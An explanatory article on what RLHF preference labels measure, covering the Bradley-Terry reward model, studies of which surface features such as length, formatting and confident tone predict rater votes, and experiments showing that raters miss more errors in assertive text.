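# What Preference Labels Measure: The Gap Between the Question Raters Are Asked and What Their Answers Encode

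## What are raters asked, and what is their answer taken to mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation or the usefulness of advice. A rater reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgments, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

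A rater (called an "annotator" or "labeler" in much of the literature) compares the responses, and the recorded judgment is a preference label. Developers treat the label as a measurement of the quality they asked about, usually helpfulness or correctness. But raters may also react to surface cues, features visible without checking the content, such as length, layout or a confident tone. If they do, the label measures something other than the quality developers asked about, and the language model is trained on that other thing.

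### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described one such pipeline in full in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

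In the next stage, a rater saw a prompt, usually one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's test interface, and ranked four to nine responses to it from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a language model whose last layer returns a single number for a prompt and a response. In the final stage, the policy, the language model that users would eventually talk to, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The raters' rankings affected the policy only through these scores.

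When raters compared responses, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. If these aims conflicted, raters put helpfulness to the user first while labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so "better" did not mean the same thing in both. The raters had not written the customers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's guess could differ from what the user intended. They described the result as alignment to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

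Converting ratings into training data discards more information. In Anthropic's early work, raters scored each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. He adds that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

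### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength, $p_i$ for item $i$, and assumes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$. For a prompt and two responses this gives

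$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The reward model's score for a response is $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The first response's score minus the second's is therefore the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first response to the second. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

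Training consists of finding the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it and $\log$ the natural logarithm. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones.

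The score $r_\theta$ is whatever quantity best predicts the raters' choices, and nothing in these formulas refers to helpfulness. The score has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A single score also forces preferences into one consistent order, so no three numbers can reproduce a pattern in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes this limit as its starting point. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what the one number has to combine: honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface the rater used.

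### What one vote teaches

Suppose a rater compares two responses to the question "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" The first is short, hedged and correct: "Probably Jupiter, at just under ten hours." The second runs to three paragraphs under neat headings and states flatly that the answer is Mercury, because Mercury is closest to the Sun and moves fastest. This is wrong because Mercury has the shortest year but takes about 59 Earth days to turn once on its axis. The rater doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up, so they vote for the second response.

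Suppose a toy reward model scores responses on just three features: whether they are correct, long, and sure-sounding. All three weights start at zero, so both responses score zero and the model gives each a 50% chance of winning. One step of training on the vote, with a step size of 1, moves each weight by half the difference between winner and loser on that feature. The weights on length and sureness each rise to 0.5, while the weight on correctness falls to −0.5 because only the losing response was correct. The model now gives the long response an 82% chance of winning.

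In a second vote, on another question, the rater picks a long, confident, correct response over a short, hesitant, wrong one. After this step, the weight on correctness is about −0.12, and the weights on length and confidence are 0.88 each. Correctness has nearly cancelled out because one vote went to a wrong answer and the other to a right one, while both votes went to the longer, more confident response.

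A real reward model learns its features from text and has billions of parameters, but its loss uses the same differences between winner and loser. The data doesn't include the rater's reason for the vote. In a harmless example from Lambert's lecture, a rater prefers "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" to "Paris." Both answers name the right city, and the longer one may well be more useful to somebody, but the label has the same form as the vote for Mercury.

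### Three assumptions

What would have to be true for such votes to mean what developers take them to mean? Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that draws on sixty years of research into surveys and judgment, find three assumptions in the standard pipeline:

1. The rater has a preference about the responses.
2. The labelling task validly captures that preference.
3. Where raters disagree, aggregating their answers recovers the true signal.

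Each assumption can fail separately. A rater who has to score a routine greeting may have no preference but must still answer. A rater who does have a preference may fail to express it because of time pressure or a forced choice between two options. Pooling the answers of people who want different things may produce an average that suits few of them. Researchers in "pluralistic alignment", who study how to train models for people with differing values, have mostly focused on the assumption about aggregation. Ghafouri and colleagues think the other two need attention first, because there is little point in perfecting how answers are aggregated when the answers may not be preferences.

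They think the standard reading of preference labels works reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. They also accept that a wavering preference can be real. If somebody chooses A over B in three of four contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A. They worry about votes that reflect no preference at all, and about votes that vary with things a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation.

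### The intended and the encoded construct

Psychologists who design tests distinguish a construct, the thing they want to measure, from an indicator, the observable response they record. Here, helpfulness is a construct and a rater's click is an indicator. The intended construct is the quality developers mean to measure with their question, and the encoded construct is the mixture of qualities that actually determines the labels. Construct validity is the degree to which the labels measure the intended construct. In the toy example, the intended construct was correctness, but after two votes the encoded construct was almost entirely length and sureness.

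Consistent ratings are not necessarily valid. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will answer consistently and express a genuine preference, but about a construct the developers may not have intended. Consistency checks alone will not detect this.

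### Random error, rater differences and systematic error

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses, and 60 choose the longer one. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41, in favour of the longer response. At least three different situations could produce that split.

In one case, the longer response is better and everybody would say so on careful reading, but the two responses are close and raters often make mistakes because they misread or are tired. This is random error. If the mistakes are independent, taking the majority of more labels corrects for it. When each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority of five raters is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time.

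Raters can also disagree without any of them making a mistake. If sixty raters prefer detailed responses and forty prefer brief ones, more labels will give a more precise estimate of that split but won't change what the forty want. A policy trained on a single score will still tend to give them the longer response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from label noise because several responses may be valid for users with different intentions.

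Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, and the longer one is wrong. Forty check it and choose the shorter one, while sixty trust its tone and choose the longer one. This is systematic error, which pushes many raters in the same direction. Collecting more labels then makes developers more certain of the wrong answer, because adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. One rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

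The defence that errors average out in large datasets therefore covers only the first situation. Ghafouri and colleagues report one case where errors did not average out, because the less consistent raters in a dataset of harm judgments also gave systematically milder ratings. A more sophisticated defence relies on statistical models with separate parameters for each rater, which can detect differences between raters but not a fault that all of them share.

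Agreement rates do not establish what the labels measure. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, which had supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high. But the rates do not show how many disagreements were mistakes and how many were differences of taste, and raters who are swayed by the same confident tone will also agree with one another. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of the groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. That is decent evidence that the labels reflect more than the quirks of particular individuals, but it does not show whether the groups share biases. Detecting shared biases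 requires information from outside the votes, such as a verified answer or a version of the response with only its length changed.

### How far developers still use human labels in 2026

Preference labels played a larger part in training in 2023 than they do now. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program checks the result, such as a mathematical answer. He describes preference training as mainly shaping style and capturing subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

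Language models have also taken over some of the human raters' work in preference training. They now often compare the responses, or they write a list of criteria for each prompt and score responses against it. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, the first that were reliable enough for the work, and gives cost and speed as reasons. A smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 by his estimate, and many new teams use no human data at all. He writes that the exact balance between human and model work in the leading developers' latest models is not publicly known, and that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public human datasets come from Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents one of them, uses it to train both Bradley-Terry reward models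 and a newer kind that writes a critique before it gives a score.

Developers still use learned preferences where no program can check the answer. In some runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a rule-based verifier scores the mathematics prompts, while a reward model, which needs no reference answer, scores the open-ended chat. Human votes are also still used to compare finished models. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous responses, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert's lecture on preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human feedback may become less central over time, but they consider it still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They extend their argument to language models that act as judges, because developers also treat those verdicts as measurements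 of something stable. The spread of verifiable rewards has left human labels with the questions that are hardest to check, where developers are least able to find out that a vote went to the wrong response.

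## Which features of a response predict the label besides its quality?

Researchers can look for the encoded construct in existing datasets. They describe each pair of responses by its features, such as a difference in length or the presence of a list, and fit a regression that predicts which response the rater chose. The toy reward model did much the same with the votes on Mercury and Jupiter, but these datasets contain thousands of real votes. A feature with a large weight helps predict the label, whether or not the developers asked raters about it.

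Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used a hand-picked list of response properties to compare the preferences of people with those of 32 language models on real conversations between users and chatbots. People were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo. They also favoured responses that supported their own stance, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. With a hand-picked list, researchers learn only about the properties they thought to include.

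In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extracted the features from seven widely used preference datasets.

### What a dataset can measure and what its raters prefer

Votes can reveal a preference only about features that differ between the two responses. If both responses in every pair use bulleted lists, the votes can't show whether raters like lists. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the features that vary within pairs, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which response wins. Developers can examine the measurable preferences before paying for any labels.

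Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the seven datasets, were asked to start conversations about values, but the responses they chose between vary in different ways. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. Community Alignment's come from one model, which was told to write four responses with "diverse values", and they differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment or social justice. None of the 31 features that the researchers describe for Community Alignment concerns refusals, so we can learn little from its votes about whether its raters mind refusals.

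### From pairs of responses to named features

The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each pair, the researchers subtract response B's embedding from response A's. The result reflects how the responses differ, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning. Next, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. Because so few can be active, each feature tends to represent one recurring kind of difference. Its value is positive if response A has more of that trait, negative if response B does, and zero if the trait doesn't distinguish them.

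To describe a feature in words, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs of responses in which the feature is especially strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each fits the description better. The researchers keep a description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset passed this test. The correlation averaged 0.33, so descriptions such as "expresses uncertainty" are approximate, and the researchers advise developers to read examples before acting on a feature.

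Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the votes:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the responses, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The researchers include length because earlier work, such as *A Long Way to Go* (2024) by Singhal and colleagues, had linked it to preference. Without the length term, many features would be proxies for length.

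They report each effect as a change in win rate, with length held constant. The change is the predicted probability that a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus the probability when it has less. For two responses of equal length, a change of +20 points means the one with the feature wins about 60% of the time and the one without it about 40%.

The researchers ran a separate regression for each feature, so the effects of overlapping features cannot be added together. LMArena, for instance, has one feature for refusing a request and another for cautious, noncommittal framing. To check for overlap, the researchers put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a joint regression for that dataset, and 47 of the 50 remained significant.

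### What predicted the votes

The table lists some of the largest effects and a few smaller ones. LMArena contains votes from visitors to the public comparison website that later became Arena. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The Reddit data consists of comments written by people, with upvotes in place of ratings.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where it occurs |
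|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
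| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting both predicted success across the datasets. Directness is close to what most people mean by helpfulness. Formatting is a surface cue, and it predicted votes even with length held constant, but it can also be useful. One Community Alignment rater, who had asked for a scenic cycling route, said the list format made the route easier to read and understand. A regression on votes cannot separate that benefit from a liking for tidy layout.

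The result for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is also ambiguous. The feature covers both responses that express uncertainty and responses that dodge the question, and raters may have been right to reject many of the dodges. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on these votes might learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty, rather than to give a helpful answer where possible. The datasets also don't show a general preference for confidence. In PRISM, expressing uncertainty instead of answering lowered the win rate by 10 points, but asserting definitive opinions also lowered it, by 8. PRISM raters apparently wanted the model to engage with contentious subjects and present more than one view.

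In Community Alignment, sustainability had a negative effect on raters' choices. Indifference to the environment is a doubtful explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request. In one, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response told them to put sustainability first and rent or buy second-hand. The rater may have objected only to the irrelevance, but a reward model trained on enough of these votes could still learn to give lower scores to environmental advice when a user needs it.

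Movva and colleagues found correlations and say they cannot be sure that any feature caused raters' choices. A model can learn a feature from a correlation alone, so the results are a useful warning about training, but they are weaker evidence about the raters' reasons.

They also provide little evidence about correctness, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The researchers thought that correctness might dominate the votes on those questions and that text embeddings probably don't capture it. The vote for Mercury, in which a confident wrong answer beat a hesitant right one, is the kind of case they tried to exclude. Li and colleagues' finding that people were less sensitive to errors is more directly relevant to that case, though it also comes from correlations in existing votes.

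### Conflicting preferences

The features are hard to compare across datasets because each dataset has its own autoencoder. Movva and colleagues therefore picked a dozen general features and had GPT-5-mini judge which response in a pair showed each feature more, using 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. They then estimated the effects as before.

Several features were preferred in some datasets and disliked in others. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users preferred an informal tone, which was the most disliked of the dozen features in PRISM. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment raters disliked them. HH-RLHF raters preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while the strongest preference in LMArena was against refusals.

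These datasets differ in their raters, instructions, prompts and sources of responses, so comparing them cannot establish which difference produced the conflict. The conflict still matters in practice because developers often combine several preference datasets, and a standard reward model cannot represent that some votes came from people swapping jokes on Reddit and others from people judging safety. Opposite preferences may cancel out or influence the model in ways nobody planned.

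Raters within a dataset disagree too. Community Alignment records which rater cast each vote, and many raters judged enough conversations for the researchers to estimate individual effects. Raters differed most on prose versus lists. Prose had an average effect of −48 points, but the researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred it.

### How much of the votes the features explain

Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to compare their interpretable features with a reward model that they trained on each dataset. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen pair that response A won higher than a randomly chosen pair that response A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over the datasets they compared, the reward model scored 0.766 and the features scored 0.672. The features achieved, on average, 67% of the reward model's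 improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement available from the full embeddings.

The two-thirds figure shows that a few nameable differences account for much of what a reward model can predict from these votes. It does not show that surface cues explain two thirds of raters' choices, because many of the features concern substance, such as whether a response gives practical suggestions, and the reward model is far from a perfect predictor.

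The share varies a lot between datasets. In LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model scored 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In HH-RLHF, they achieved only 30%, scoring 0.587 against 0.789. Most of that shortfall was present before the autoencoder was applied, since even the full embeddings of the HH-RLHF responses reached only 0.647. Giving the predictor information about how each response related to its prompt raised this to 0.674. Some of the remaining gap may reflect whether a response was correct for its particular prompt, which is hard to judge from the response alone.

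Some Community Alignment raters wrote down why they chose a response. The method never used these explanations, so they provide a separate check on its results. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. A match doesn't prove that a feature caused the choice, because people don't always know why they chose something, but the gap makes it unlikely that the features are just statistical artefacts.

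### Relabelling the votes against refusals

In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response had usually declined a toxic request and the other had complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Visitors also voted against responses that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points. That effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of being refused cannot fully explain it.

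They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained a small reward model on the altered data. RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models prefer the right response. On its safety questions, the model trained on the original votes chose correctly 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After 1,000 reversals, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the parts of the test unrelated to safety.

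This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and observed the result. It shows that the votes against refusals made the reward model less safe, by the standard of that test. The votes may still have been accurate reports of what the visitors preferred, since many of them had presumably written the request themselves and wanted it fulfilled. The researchers decided that a safe model should not learn that preference. In this experiment they trained only a reward model, not a policy.

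The same votes affect the public rankings of language models. LMArena computes its Elo ratings from wins and losses. When Movva and colleagues recalculated them with the 1,000 labels reversed, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Language models and human raters differ only modestly in their preferences about refusals. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses the same measure to compare the two. The largest gap on this feature was for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Directly fulfilling a sensitive request had an effect on its preferences about four points lower than on people's.

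### Does a longer answer win because it contains more?

Movva and colleagues hold length constant to study other features. But longer answers often contain more information, and a rater who chooses one may want that information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of length and content in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They assume that the quality a judge perceives depends on the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much content a text carries given the prompt.

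Most of their experiments used GPT-4 as the judge. In one, they pasted the same response three times in a row, which added length but no information. The tripled version won less than half of its comparisons with ordinary responses, so length alone did not make GPT-4 prefer a response. In another, GPT-4 wrote answers within set length ranges. Its win rate against the standard reference answers rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67% at 913 words. Entropy does not measure whether the information is true or whether the user needed it, so a long answer full of invented detail could score well.

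Hu and colleagues also ran a study with 25 technology workers who knew language models well. They compared responses to 805 instructions with reference answers from GPT-4. Some responses came from models told to be concise, others from models told to be detailed. The researchers then repeated the comparison with new reference answers about as long as the response being tested.

| Model that wrote the response | Concise: standard reference | Concise: length-matched reference | Detailed: standard reference | Detailed: length-matched reference |
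|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 29.6% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% | 7.2% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 45.5% | 40.0% |

For GPT-4, matching the lengths cut the gap between detailed and concise answers from 51 points to 26. For the other two models the gap shrank much less, from 40 points to 35 and from 36 to 31. Detailed answers kept much of their advantage after the lengths were matched, which may be due to the extra information or to anything else that changes when a model writes a more thorough answer. GPT-4 also wrote new references to a word limit for the matched comparison, and some may have been better or worse than the originals for reasons unrelated to length.

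Hu and colleagues attribute the length bias of language models to human labelling, and note that chosen responses are generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets. The pattern doesn't come entirely from people's votes, because in one of these datasets GPT-4 wrote the replacements for the original chosen responses, so their length partly reflects how GPT-4 writes.

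## Do raters still respond to these features when the content is held fixed?

Regressions on existing votes can't show whether raters like formatting for its own sake, because stronger models may write better answers and lay them out more neatly. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes votes from the French comparison site Compar:IA, has the same limit. Correcting the site's model ratings for formatting changes them, but the votes can't show whether the correction removed a bias or part of the models' real quality. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the presentation while holding the content fixed.

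### Building a perturbation experiment

In a perturbation experiment, researchers change one feature of a response, keep everything else as constant as they can, and measure how raters' judgments change. For the question about the planet with the shortest day, they could write a hedged and a confident version of both the right answer (Jupiter) and the wrong one (Mercury). Each rater scores one version, chosen at random. If the confident versions get reliably higher scores, the wording caused the difference, because random assignment leaves no other systematic difference between the groups.

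This reasoning holds only if the edit did what the researchers intended. To check, they ask other people how confident each version sounds, a step called a manipulation check. They also need to measure each version's true quality independently, because an edit meant to change only the tone may add or remove mistakes. If raters then report fewer errors, they could have overlooked more of them, or there could have been fewer to find.

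Each kind of judgment should come from a different group of raters, because doing one task affects how raters do the next. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected overall scores from raters who had just worked through a checklist of errors and from raters who had never seen it. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error.

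Attention checks identify raters who click without reading. For theirs, Hosking and colleagues included responses that the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. A rater who reads attentively but still trusts a confident tone would pass such a check.

### Rewriting twice

Editing hundreds of responses by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to do it, but the model tends to change more than they asked for. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) documents how rewriting distorts the certainty a text expresses. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters favoured language models' paraphrases of scientific texts over the originals for clarity and excitement. If raters prefer a rewritten response to the original, they may be responding to the model's writing style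 rather than to the feature the researchers meant to change.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each response twice so that unintended changes don't distort the comparison. The method measures what reward models respond to, but the same logic applies to human raters. Suppose raters give a hedged response with a few typos an average of 3.0 out of 5, and that a confident tone adds 0.2 points and clean spelling adds 0.4. A language model asked to make the response confident also fixes the typos, so the rewrite scores 3.6, and comparing it with the original makes confidence look worth 0.6. If the model then rewrites its own text back into a hedged tone, the spelling stays clean and the score is 3.4. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.2, which is the effect of confidence alone.

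Comparing a response with a single rewrite can get the direction of an effect wrong. If a confident original with typos scores 3.2 and its hedged, typo-free rewrite scores 3.4, confidence appears to lower the score by 0.2 points. If a second rewrite restores the confident tone, still without typos, and scores 3.6, comparing the two rewrites gives an increase of 0.2 points for confidence.

In symbols, let $w$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite that adds the feature, $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that removes it, and $R$ the score. The estimated effect for one response is

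$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } w=1,\\[4pt] R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w=0. \end{cases}$$

In both cases, $\delta$ is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and the original's score does not enter the calculation. The average of $\delta$ over all responses estimates the average treatment effect, the change in score from adding the feature and nothing else. Researchers can also average over only the responses that originally had the feature, or only those that lacked it. Reber and colleagues warn that these two averages can differ a lot.

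Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption fails if, for example, the model lengthens responses when it rewrites them to hedge and shortens them when it rewrites them to sound sure, because the difference in length then doesn't cancel. The second fails if typos bother raters more in a confident response than in a hedged one. Reber and colleagues don't claim that every rewriter meets these conditions.

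The method takes a lot of work with human raters, because someone has to judge two new versions of every response. The experiments below used other safeguards, and some held the content fixed only loosely.

### Raters missed more errors in assertive text

Hosking and colleagues began by asking which errors an overall score reflects. They took requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and collected 900 responses from four language models of 2023 and from the reference texts in the datasets. One group of raters marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error:

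- harmful or offensive content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- ignoring a required format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, such as changing a fact from the article to be summarised
- self-contradiction

A different group of raters scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then predicted these scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, which gives zero weight to predictors that help little. Each remaining weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had by far the most influence, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less. The four types with zero weight, including harmful content, were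 also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of responses, so the result doesn't show that raters tolerate harmful content.

The low weight for factual errors could mean that raters didn't notice them, or that they noticed but didn't mind. The regression can't distinguish the two, because its only data on errors are other raters' marks. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. They also marked more factual errors in responses written for a different request, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a quick overall impression and let it influence the separate judgments.

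Their second experiment varied the style. Before each request they inserted a preamble, an instruction that the model saw but the raters did not. In one preamble, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. In the other three, they asked for a cautious, uncertain response, for simple words, as if for a child, or for technical language. Together with a baseline that had no preamble, this produced 1,500 responses. A third group of raters confirmed that the preambles changed assertiveness and complexity as intended, although simply worded responses also came across as less assertive.

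The three researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Preamble | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
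| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

The raters reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses but less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones, even though the instructions had told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The pattern was the same for inconsistency with the request, which raters found in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

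The preambles also changed the content. The cautious one raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The true error rate therefore changed along with the tone, and the result depends on the researchers' labels to separate the two. Hosking and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, produced those labels themselves and concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. With 300 responses spread over five conditions, each rate in the researchers' column is based on about 60 responses at most, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three errors. The comparison between cautious and assertive responses is more reliable. Raters reported fewer errors in the assertive responses even though the researchers found more.

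Raters' overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could also run the other way, since raters may see an answer as more assertive because it is good. The preambles provide somewhat better evidence. Responses to the assertive preamble scored slightly above the baseline, and responses to the cautious preamble scored lowest. But a cautious preamble can also make a model less useful by leading it to refuse requests or say less, so some of the lower score was probably deserved.

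### Changing only the words that express confidence

A later experiment controlled the content much more tightly. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 800 participants one image with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They then varied the tone by changing individual expressions, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" to make the reasoning sound hedged, or "definitely" and "it is evident that" to make it sound confident.

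To hold content fixed, the researchers had a language model screen the sound reasoning for errors and two people review it. After planting the errors, they screened the texts again. Two people confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended one in 3.3%. The researchers also tested whether changing the tone had altered surface features such as length.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged items, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. In a regression that accounted for the type of error, confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% relative to neutral wording. These percentages appear to include items with sound reasoning, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed items on average across all tones. Participants may therefore have reported fewer errors in confident items partly because they raised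 fewer false alarms. The effect is still in the same direction as the one Hosking and colleagues found, and the content changed far less here.

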